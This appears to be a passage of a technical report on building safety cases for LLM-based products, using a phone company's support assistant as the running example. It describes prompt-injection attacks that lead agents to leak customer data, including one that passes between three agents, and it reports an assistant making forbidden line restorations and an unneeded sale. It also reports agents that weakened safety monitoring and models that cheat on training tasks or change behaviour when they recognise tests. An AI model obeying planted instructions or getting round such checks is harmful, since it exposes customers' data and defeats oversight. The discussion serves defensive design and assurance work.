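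A gate on tool calls guarantees that the product never carries out a call that the rule forbids, whatever the model proposes. This is easiest for actions that are wrong in every context, such as deleting a live database. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for systems that intercept an agent's actions, points out that whether many actions are acceptable depends on what came before. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but reading the records and then emailing them to an outside address is a breach. Errico proposes a gate that keeps a history of the session and can defer an action until it has more information. The gate would also assess whether an action fits what the user meant. Code can check a history exactly, but working out what the user meant requires interpreting language, so that part of the gate offers no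 comparable guarantee.

Information-flow control deals with such sequences more strictly. The product attaches a label to each piece of data, for instance "private to this customer", and anything derived from that data inherits the label. Rules then set which tools may receive data with each label. Labelled data cannot reach a forbidden destination, even if the model tries to send it there. This guarantee depends on correct labels, and it does not cover what the model writes to a permitted destination.

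*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) combines a guarantee of this kind with a weaker defence. Each input has a trust level based on its source: the operator, the user, a retrieved document or the web. A combination of inputs takes the lowest level among them, and an action needs a minimum level. Because there are finitely many levels, Shkolnikov can check them all to prove that no untrusted input can authorise an action. No such proof exists for the text of the answer, so Shkolnikov measured how often it resisted attacks. With a 26-billion-parameter model, cleaning up the untrusted inputs and marking their origin raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94%, which fell to 87% when attackers adapted to the defence. A safety case should present the proof and the measurements separately, since the proof holds for every run in which its assumptions are true and the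 percentages describe particular sets of attacks.

### Separating the plan from untrusted text

The attacks in that experiment are prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a web page might contain a planted instruction for any assistant reading it to forward the customer's details. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction.

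CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text out of the planning. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a short program that calls the tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code allows or denies the call based on that record.

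Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the guarantee as limiting the agent to paths already in the program. Untrusted text may decide which branch the program follows, but it cannot add a new one. It can still corrupt a value inside a permitted step, which the policies are meant to prevent. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

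Policies also block harmless work. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and write to him. The address comes from untrusted text, so a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients will block the message. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In another 22, the policies allowed the plan but it failed to complete the task, and the policies blocked at least 17 more. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by contrast, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent.

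Part of the disagreement is probably about which model does the planning. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks and found that CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. On their attack benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. They warn against treating this as immunity, because in a large earlier test, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model. An integrator might still reasonably ask whether CaMeL's guarantee justifies a 13-point drop in task success.

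The guarantee also has limits that an integrator could miss. If a user asks the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says, obeying the file is the task, and a record of where the text came from can't distinguish a good instruction from a planted one. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independently designed systems all have trouble with cases like this. The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent copied the retrieved text into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing data between agents through a separate channel stopped the attack.

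CaMeL has a more basic problem in the phone company's case because it trusts the user's request. In H3, the dangerous person may be the user, who has typed in a former partner's phone number. No planted text is involved, and the program that looks up the profile does exactly what the user asked, so only a gate that checks who is asking would help.

### A verified fallback

The Simplex architecture comes from control engineering, and *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists four parts: a high-performance controller that learns, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers. The learning controller runs the system until the monitor detects that the system is approaching the edge of the safe region, and then the simpler safe controller takes over.

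Winther and Fredriksen set out three claims that a safety case for such a design has to support:

- The monitor detects when the system leaves its defined bounds, and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The fallback can keep the system safe from that point on.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the fallback to fail.

If all three hold, the system stays safe no matter what the AI does. The design suits processes that change slowly, because they leave enough time for the handover. A chat message takes effect as soon as the customer reads it, so the monitor would have to inspect each message before the product sends it.

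The support assistant's natural fallback is a fixed menu and a hand-off to staff. This is reasonable for H1, since a suspended line whose contract has ended can stay suspended while staff investigate. But a suspended phone line is not safe in the way a stopped train is, because the customer may need to call for help. GURU applies Simplex to AI agents in engineering and operations, where a validated solver can do the same calculation as the agent, though more slowly or less well. No verified program can take over a conversation about emergency calls. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) accordingly treats the adaptation of Simplex to language-model agents as an open question.

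### From a hazard to a formal rule: the calendar agent

None of these designs specifies which rules an integrator should enforce. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives the rules from an STPA hazard analysis and then turns them into constraints on tools and data.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails Bob, giving the appointment as the reason in the subject line. There is no attacker, and each tool works correctly.

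Doshi and colleagues list the people affected, what each of them values and how they could lose it. The user values privacy and the other attendees value timely news, which leads to two requirements. REQ1 limits notification emails to essential details of the event and bars private information unless the user has explicitly authorised it. REQ2 requires the agent to promptly notify all the other attendees whenever it updates an event.

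Code cannot enforce either requirement as written, because words such as "essential" and "promptly" need interpretation. Doshi and colleagues therefore refine them into specifications. SPEC1 constrains information flow. It treats all details of an event as private from people who are not attending, and anything derived from private information as at least as private. Users may confirm the labels, and every email must leave out data that is private from its recipient. SPEC2 constrains order by requiring that each update be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

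The specifications are easier to check than the requirements, but they do not mean quite the same thing. An email that gave Bob the wrong time would satisfy SPEC2 but would not usefully notify him of the change.

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers of enforcement. The last column below applies the tiers to the support assistant.

| Tier | What it does | Calendar agent | Support assistant |
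|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses automatically | Private data going into an email | Restoring a line whose contract has ended |
| Mustlist | Requires a step | One email to each attendee after an update | A diagnostic check between the last change and a claim that the fault is fixed |
| Allowlist | Permits without asking | The first notification to each attendee | Looking up the line of a customer who has proved their identity |
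| Confirmation | Asks the user first | Including private information in an email | Selling a top-up |

The tiers let a developer require confirmation only when it matters, since people who see too many requests for approval stop reading them. Developers can also choose how cautious to be. A strict developer could forbid all emails once the agent has listed the calendar, while a more relaxed one could allow emails that follow an approved template.

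All this depends on labels, such as one marking the title of the appointment as private. Many products connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard in which such labels are optional. Doshi and colleagues would make them compulsory. Each tool would need labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential and how far to trust its output. A label could also be "unsure", which would trigger a request for confirmation. A company can vouch for the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

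Doshi and colleagues checked the design by describing it in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Their description includes the tools, the messages with their labels, and a condition that becomes true if private data reaches a tool that should not have it. Alloy's analyser goes through every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed size. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying the attendees.

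This is good evidence that the rules work together, but it comes from analysing a design, without a language model or a real email tool. The analyser would have missed a leak that needed a longer sequence than it covered, or one caused by a wrong label. The component that would intercept real tool calls has yet to be built. Doshi and colleagues also limit their case to agents with a narrow task, because they doubt that anyone can write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

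### A gate for the ended contract

H1 needs less machinery than the calendar. A gate for it might look like this:

```
WHEN the model proposes to restore line L:
    start a database transaction
        record = read L from the billing database now
        IF the read fails OR the end date is missing:
            refuse, and pass the conversation to staff
        ELSE IF record.end_date is earlier than today:
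            refuse, and send the approved explanation
        ELSE:
            restore L
    end the transaction
    log the proposal, the record and the decision
```

The gate ignores anything in the prompt about the contract and reads the record directly. The transaction stops other programs from changing the record between the check and the restoration. The gate prevents H1 only if four assumptions hold, and a safety case should state each one.

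Every restoration has to pass through the gate. Staff restore some lines by hand, and another tool might restore one as a side effect, for instance when it moves a customer to a new plan. The billing system's permissions should therefore let only the gate's own account restore a line.

The record has to be accurate and up to date. Reading it at the last moment avoids relying on an old copy in the prompt, but the record itself can still be wrong if somebody forgot to enter a renewal or a cancellation has not yet arrived from another system. The company can estimate how often this happens by comparing a sample of records with the signed contracts.

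The rule itself has to be right. Engineers have to check the date field, the last day of the contract and the time zone, but they can review and test a rule this short almost completely. This is the main advantage of basing the safety argument on checks like this one.

Finally, the model must be unable to alter the gate. None of the support assistant's tools should be able to change the gate's code, settings or permissions. This assumption is much harder to rely on for a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

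Computer security has a similar list of requirements. As Shkolnikov explains, a reference monitor, the part that decides whether to allow an operation, must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to verify completely. An instruction in a prompt has none of these properties. The list does not require the records to be accurate, which is perhaps the assumption most likely to fail at a phone company.

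Writing such assumptions into the argument as possible objections can keep them visible. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) do this in safety-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, calling a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". Their template for a monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. The gate above mainly guards behaviour, but its refusal when the database does not respond is a small health check.

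If the four assumptions hold, the phone company can replace its model without rewriting this part of the safety case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) says this promise makes such designs attractive when models change faster than anyone can recertify the product. It also warns that nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which the promise holds, and that a common way of certifying gates violates them. The promise seems to hold for H1, because the gate's only input from the model is a line number.

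### Obligations and free text

A gate can only allow or block actions that the model proposes. If a customer has paid and the model never proposes to restore the line, the gate has nothing to inspect and the customer stays cut off. The "mustlist" in the calendar example has the same problem, because a component that intercepts tool calls can detect a missing email but cannot allow a call that the model never made.

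In CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. One of their rules for a computer security team requires that any incident ticket the agent opens is eventually resolved or passed to a specialist. CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express that rule because they look at each call on its own. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of possible states, uses a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks the rule, and sends any such path back to the model for repair. It caught all seven unsafe plans the researchers wrote, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had deliberately chosen mostly rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express, so the comparison shows what kind of rule each system can express, not how often either would catch a real mistake.

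This works only if a complete plan exists in advance, and a support chat usually develops one message at a time. The phone company could more simply take the obligation away from the model by having a program check the accounts every few minutes and restore each line whose bills are paid and whose contract is still running. The calendar developer could likewise write a single tool that moves a meeting and notifies everyone in it.

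H4 is harder to check for because the dangerous action is sending a message. A filter that held back any message containing "emergency" or "ambulance" would stop "we cannot guarantee emergency calls", which is the right thing to tell the customer. It would let through "yes, you're fully covered again", which could be a fatal answer to a question about calling an ambulance. Even a filter that interpreted every sentence correctly would have no information about whether the call will connect.

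### Narrower products and more varied checks

People who hold this view have two replies, and the first is to narrow the product until ordinary checks are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception on a public road but not on its own fenced track. The phone company could stop the model from writing about emergency calls and offer a button that opens a page approved by staff. It could also have ordinary code add a fixed warning to every message that follows a restoration. The restoration is an event in the billing system, so this code would not need to understand the conversation.

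Each of these steps reduces the risk but also makes the language model less useful. Some risk remains, because a customer can ignore the button and type the question, and the model can contradict the warning in the same message. The company could prevent this by making the model choose all its replies from an approved list, but the model would then only help customers search a fixed menu.

The other reply is to add checks that differ from the model and from one another. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some checks on language will themselves need AI, and ask for checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than what they monitor. They expect less from safeguards inside the model, which depend on the same reading of the situation as the answer. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further, arguing that no single layer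 of enforcement is adequate for language-model agents, however well engineered. That seems too strong for H1 alone, where one gate provides nearly all the protection, but it is plausible for an assistant that also writes free text.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a nuclear power station as their example of layered protection. The control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in if the plant drifts, and a simple shutdown system guarantees safety if both of the others fail. The limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rare, but the safety case relies on the shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim that layers fail independently, and they call it simplistic to multiply the layers' failure rates.

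The assistant could use the same structure for restorations, with a second model to query doubtful proposals and the gate as the last layer. Messages about emergency calls have no equivalent of the shutdown system, so the last layer would have to be another model or a member of staff. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. A staff member could at least ask which phone the customer has and where they are, but only if the product detects that the conversation needs a person.

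## The view that the model itself must be assured as a component

The support assistant has to detect when a conversation turns to emergency calls. A customer may write "will 999 work now?", but may also write "so I'm all set to go hiking?", which contains no word that a filter could look for. The language model is the component most likely to detect that the second customer is asking about emergency calls, and it also writes the answer. People who hold the third view conclude that the model must meet part of the safety requirement, and that somebody must produce evidence that it does.

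The case for this view is strongest for hazards like H4, where no simple gate is enough. A check that judges whether a sentence amounts to a promise needs to understand language about as well as the model does, so in practice it will be another language model. The company then faces the same task of showing that a language model works.

Bloomfield and Rushby reject this view because they think nobody can show that an opaque model fails rarely enough to be safe. Their objection matters more when the model must meet a larger share of the safety requirement, and engineers have a method for deciding that share.

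### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, which was developed at the University of York. Four of its six authors later worked on the BIG argument with Habli and colleagues, and the two fit together. AMLAS covers only the machine-learned component. It takes the safety requirements of the whole system as input and records the assumption that they are correct. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

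In the first stage, scoping, the team decides what the component must contribute to the system's safety. For a self-driving car, the detector might have to locate any pedestrian on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The component can contribute less if ordinary components provide redundancy or if a person oversees the result. The team therefore has to show little about the support assistant's model for H1, where a gate provides most of the protection, and much more for H4.

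The team then turns this share into requirements it can measure on a model. For instance, the box that the detector draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. AMLAS always requires both performance and robustness. A robust model continues to perform well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they manage to write down. They consider even a credible set of requirements very hard to formalise in an open environment.

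In the next stage, data management, the team assembles separate data for development, internal testing and final verification, and checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Completeness is hard to achieve even in small problems. With 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations to cover.

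In the learning stage, developers train several candidate models, choose one and record their reasons. In the verification stage that follows, people sufficiently independent of the developers try to make the chosen model fail, using data the developers have never seen. They may also prove some properties mathematically. Such proofs often concern small changes to the pixels of a single image, so they are little evidence of how well the model will work in rain.

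In the last stage, deployment, the team connects the model to the rest of the system, tests it in realistic scenarios and shows that the system stays safe when the model makes the errors the team predicts. The team also monitors whether the assumptions behind the earlier evidence still hold. If engineers tested a detector only in daylight, for example, the car should hand control to the driver when the light fades. The team repeats this stage whenever it updates the component.

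An integrator that rents its model can carry out only some of this:

| AMLAS stage | What the phone company can do with a rented model |
|---|---|
| Scoping | All of it, starting from its own hazard analysis |
| Requirements | All of it |
| Data management | Build its own verification data; it has no control over the training data |
| Learning | None of the training; it can choose among finished models and write the prompt |
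| Verification | Test as much as it can afford; it cannot prove properties of a model whose internals it cannot see |
| Deployment | Most of it; it can monitor the model's outputs but not its internal states |

Using only part of the method has a precedent. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case for a finished component of an open-source self-driving system, the part that predicts where other road users will go. They followed an adaptation of AMLAS for systems already in operation, which keeps only scoping, requirements and deployment. The adaptation also includes an analysis of how later changes would affect the safety case, but they lacked the driving and simulation data for it and describe their case as static. The phone company can do better on verification because it can ask its model as many questions as it is willing to pay for.

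The missing stages still weaken the argument, because in AMLAS the evidence about data and training gives a reader grounds to believe that good test results will hold up on new inputs. Without that evidence, the phone company must rely much more on its own tests. AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, mostly classifiers, and a chat message has no single correct label.

The rule that whoever trains a model should not see the verification data carries over well. The phone company's nearest equivalent to training is rewording the prompt repeatedly until the answers improve. Whoever does this should not see the verification questions, or the prompt will end up fitting those questions and perhaps few others.

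### Software of unknown provenance

Makers of medical devices have long had to use software they did not write and whose development they cannot inspect. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls this software of unknown provenance (SOUP). The standard sorts software into three safety classes, and failure of Class C software could cause death or serious injury. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* explains that makers must manage the risk from third-party components in proportion to the harm those components could do.

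For software that cannot injure anyone (Class A), the manufacturers' guide MedDeviceGuide describes the duty as basic identification of the component and a review of its known anomalies. Once the device is on the market, the maker must watch for new anomalies and security flaws. If the component changes, the maker must assess the effect on the device, verify again that the component meets its requirements, and update the risk documents.

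The phone company does not have to follow IEC 62304, because the support assistant is not a medical device. The comparison is still useful because the standard lets a maker use a component with an unknown history if the maker states what it needs from the component and checks that the component meets those needs. A safety case could include a language model on the same terms. By analogy, H4 would put the model in the standard's strictest class.

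Two parts of the SOUP approach work less well for a model. The list of known anomalies for an ordinary software library might include a wrong result on 29 February, which the device maker can reproduce and avoid, but nobody can list all the questions that lead a language model to a wrong answer. The device maker can also usually decide when to install a new version of a library. Lee and colleagues point out that with a rented model, updates outside the owner's control undermine the assumption that the approved configuration can be frozen. The phone company should therefore ask for a fixed, dated version of the model and for notice before the provider withdraws it.

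*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* notes that many open-source language models would count as SOUP if a company built a medical product on them. It concludes that upstream companies need new duties to document their models, because without that documentation the product's maker cannot test the parts properly or estimate the risks.

### A component requirement for H4

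A requirement for the support assistant's model might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

```
REQUIREMENT
When a customer asks, directly or by implication, whether a phone can
reach the emergency services, the reply must:
  (a) not state or imply that a call will connect
  (b) not discourage the customer from trying to call
  (c) advise the customer to have another way to call for help

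TEST CONDITIONS
The exact deployment that the company intends to release.
240 situations, made by combining:
  5 ways of raising the subject, from a plain question to a hint
  4 states of the line: active, just restored, suspended, ended
  2 locations: at home, abroad
  3 retrieval results: right page, wrong page, no page
  2 points in the chat: first message, after a long exchange
4 wordings of each situation = 960 prompts

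REPEAT COUNT
5 runs of each prompt = 4,800 replies

PASS LEVEL
(a) and (b): no failures in any run
(c): at least 99% of all replies, and at least 18 of the 20 replies
     in every situation
```

The requirement covers only what the model writes, because the model cannot know whether the call would connect. Part (b) prevents a model from passing part (a) by telling everyone that their phone cannot make emergency calls. Such a model would never make a false promise, but somebody in danger might not try a phone that works. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying on a single measure tends to produce systems that pass their tests but still behave in ways nobody intended.

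The test includes wrong and missing pages because the retrieval step will sometimes fail, and the model should still not promise anything when it does. Part (c) sets a separate limit for each situation because the overall score could be 99% even if one situation failed every time. If all 20 replies in one of the 240 situations left out the advice, the overall score would fall by less than half a percentage point.

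People also have to judge the 4,800 replies, and they will disagree about whether "you should be fine" is a promise. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model's errors fell by 30% after the researchers replaced labels decided by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the specialists settled by adjudication. The phone company could have two people judge each doubtful reply and discuss any they disagree on.

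The pass level for (a) and (b) is zero failures because a single wrong reply could lead to a death. The model could pass and still sometimes fail in use, and how low a failure rate the result supports depends on the sample size. Comparing the model with people would help the company interpret the result. In another eye-disease study that Hawkins and colleagues describe, eight specialists classified the same cases as the model. The model labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one of the specialists did so 20 times. The phone company could similarly put a sample of its test questions to its own support staff. If the staff make false promises fairly often, the model might be an improvement even if it narrowly fails the test.

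The requirement applies only when the customer raises the subject. It does not help a customer who assumes, without saying so, that a restored line can make emergency calls, so the company still needs the fixed warning that ordinary code adds after each restoration. Scoping in AMLAS should produce this sort of division, in which the code responds to events in the billing system and the model responds to what the customer writes.

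### Accuracy and consistency

The repeat count is there because a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. It has 544 questions, written in families of four close variants, that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

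The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested got between 96% and 98% of the answers right on a single try. Given four tries, these models could solve every family of variants. But when a family counted as solved only if a model succeeded consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants, the average for the five fell to 86%, and the best reached 92%. Other models did far worse. The largest gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved consistently was 80 percentage points.

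These figures do not predict how the support assistant would do on H4. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in a panel of five had failed it, so the test has a disproportionate number of questions that are hard for models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the support assistant handles only text. The test also used single questions without tools, while a support chat has many turns. A strong model answering plain text questions might well be more consistent than 86%, but given the spread between models, a company that picks a cheaper one for its support chat can't assume the same.

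Consistency also matters more when an engineer wants to mark a situation as safe than when the phone company wants to know what share of its customers will get a wrong answer. The average over single tries is the right measure of that share, as long as the questions resemble those that customers ask. But one correct reply about a suspended line abroad is weak evidence that the next customer in that situation, who will use different words, will also get a correct reply.

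### What providers supply

The phone company cannot see how the provider chose its data or trained the model, so it has to rely on documents for those stages of AMLAS.

The leading providers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran, the weaknesses they found and the safeguards they added. An integrator can use it to choose between models and to decide what to test. For example, if the card says that the model tends to agree with users who sound certain, the H4 test should include customers who insist that their phone will work. The integrator cannot get the failure rate for H4 from the card, because the provider ran its tests without the phone company's prompt, documents or customers. A change of setting can greatly affect the results of even much simpler models. Hawkins and colleagues note that predictions of which Covid-19 patients would die in intensive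 care were highly sensitive to each hospital's criteria for admission.

Providers also publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers catastrophic and "systemic" risks, so an integrator may infer that OpenAI has looked for dangers on that scale. It offers little evidence about H4, which would harm people one at a time.

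OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training come closer to the data and learning stages of AMLAS. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises them. People and automated tools should review the training data, and AI agents should find and repair training tasks in which a model could score well by cheating. Developers should also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. Before a training run starts or continues, a colleague has to look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a "dissent report", and any of the senior leaders reviewing the case can veto the run.

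If OpenAI follows these guidelines, an integrator may infer that several people have looked for ways training could go wrong, and that at least one of them was assigned to disagree. This is useful evidence about the process, but it does not show how a particular version of the model answers questions about emergency calls. The integrator will probably not see the safety case itself. According to 卜, OpenAI intends to open these documents to internal oversight bodies and to give auditors enough access to check them. It would publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents and notify affected third parties as soon as possible. The phone company could ask for a similar promise in its contract, so that it hears about a newly discovered fault in the model before its customers do.

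The EU AI Act of 2024 gives integrators a legal claim to some information. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, and must keep it up to date. The documentation has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets out the minimum contents:

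- the tasks the provider intends the model for, and its acceptable use policy
- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means an integrator needs, such as instructions for use
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it.

Providers may still protect trade secrets. The phone company can use this documentation to describe its deployment accurately and to check that the provider permits its planned use. It may learn, for instance, that the provider does not intend the model for advice in emergencies, which would be a strong reason to keep the model away from that subject. But the minimum list does not include test results or error rates, so a provider could supply every item on it without giving the phone company any figures for its safety case.

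The duty does not apply to providers of free and open-source models unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that uses an exempt model may therefore receive less documentation. But it can run the model on its own computers, keep the version fixed, monitor its internal states and train it further, so it could carry out parts of AMLAS that a company renting a model has to leave out.

### Whether trained behaviour carries over

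A provider's evidence is more useful to an integrator if behaviour that a model learns in one setting carries over to others. Suppose a provider trains its model to express uncertainty about medical and legal questions, and tests show that it does. If this behaviour carries over, the model should also express uncertainty about whether a customer's phone will reach an ambulance.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found some transfer of this kind in older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite a different task from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped, as did stories in which AIs behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in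 the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of the same company gave a more pessimistic assessment, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, so it has less detail behind it than an experiment. But it comes from people who can see much more of Anthropic's internal evidence than outsiders can, and a company has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its own training.

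The two findings are compatible because some kinds of training seem to carry over well, while much of what developers try does not. An integrator usually cannot tell which kind of training produced the behaviour described in a system card. The integrator can therefore reasonably expect good behaviour on H4 from the provider's results, and then test for it in the actual deployment. A poor result in that test should outweigh a good result in the system card.

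The experiment by Kutasov and colleagues is also relevant to what the phone company might do after a poor result. Some providers let customers train a rented model further on their own examples, so the company could write a few hundred sample answers to questions about emergency calls. The model would probably improve on similar questions. To find out whether it had improved on anything else, the company would need new questions from somebody who had not seen the examples.

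## The view that the deployed product must be measured, and measured again after each change

Testing the retrained model on new questions would show how it answers, but customers never use the model alone. The responses they get depend on the combination of the prompt, the retrieval step, the model, the gate and their own earlier messages. Supporters of the fourth view doubt that anyone can predict how this combination will behave from its parts. They would run the exact deployment end to end many times before release, count the failures, and keep counting once customers are using it.

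H1 is a good example. In Huang's recordings, only complete runs revealed the forbidden restorations. Separate tests of the lookup tool and the policy text would have found nothing wrong, and the model might even have passed a quiz on the policy.

A failure rate means little unless we know which runs it describes. Huang requires every statistical claim about a deployment to name the distribution of runs it covers, and notes that a published set of recordings does not specify one. For the phone company, the distribution might be all the conversations that customers will start next month. The company could approximate it by drawing opening messages at random from last year's chats with human staff. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe an operating system whose reliability differs greatly between sites. They knew of no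 way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Simulating customers with a language model adds a further approximation, because the model may write more clearly than a frightened person.

### The bound from runs without failures

If the product fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Butler and Finelli use the same model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, where they give the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

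If a test of *n* runs produces no failures, *p* is probably small. To find out how small, the tester asks how high *p* could be before such a clean result became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
    1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

This value of *p* is the upper bound at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were above it, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

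| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

To support a bound of 0.1%, the company needs 2,995 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 runs with one. Good products will sometimes fail the test. A product that fails once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs.

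### Repeated runs of one task

The formula assumes independent runs, but benchmarks often break this assumption by running each task several times. The telecom recordings cover 114 tasks with four trials each, or 456 runs. One policy rule allows the assistant at most one tool call per message, and the assistant followed it in every run. Entering 456 in the formula gives a bound of 0.66%. Huang instead enters the number of tasks, 114, and gets 2.6%, about four times as high.

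If the task alone determined whether the assistant broke the rule, the second, third and fourth trials would always agree with the first and add no information. If the trials were independent, all 456 would count. The usual case is somewhere in between. By a standard approximation from survey statistics, if trials of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the 456 runs would carry as much information as about 182 independent ones, and the bound would be 1.6%. But the correlation cannot be estimated from a test without failures, so 2.6% is the defensible bound for a safety case.

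The H4 test described earlier has the same structure. Its 4,800 replies come from 960 prompts, which are rewordings of 240 situations. If no reply contained a false promise, the bound on the test's false-promise rate would be 0.06% counting replies, 0.3% counting prompts, and 1.2% counting situations. Even the 1.2% figure would not bound how often customers get a false promise, because engineers chose the situations to cover the possibilities, and customers will not raise them in equal proportions. To bound that rate, the company also needs a random sample of real customer questions.

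A clean result also covers only what the test looked for. In 181 applicable runs, the assistant never broke the rule that it must check a customer's usage before selling a top-up, yet one of those runs is the H2 sale of a gigabyte the customer didn't need.

### Very low failure rates

The classic objection to relying on tests comes from aviation. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see one failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough. Using data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time, they estimated that one of the programs would have become reliable enough after 23 bugs were removed, and that finding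 the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

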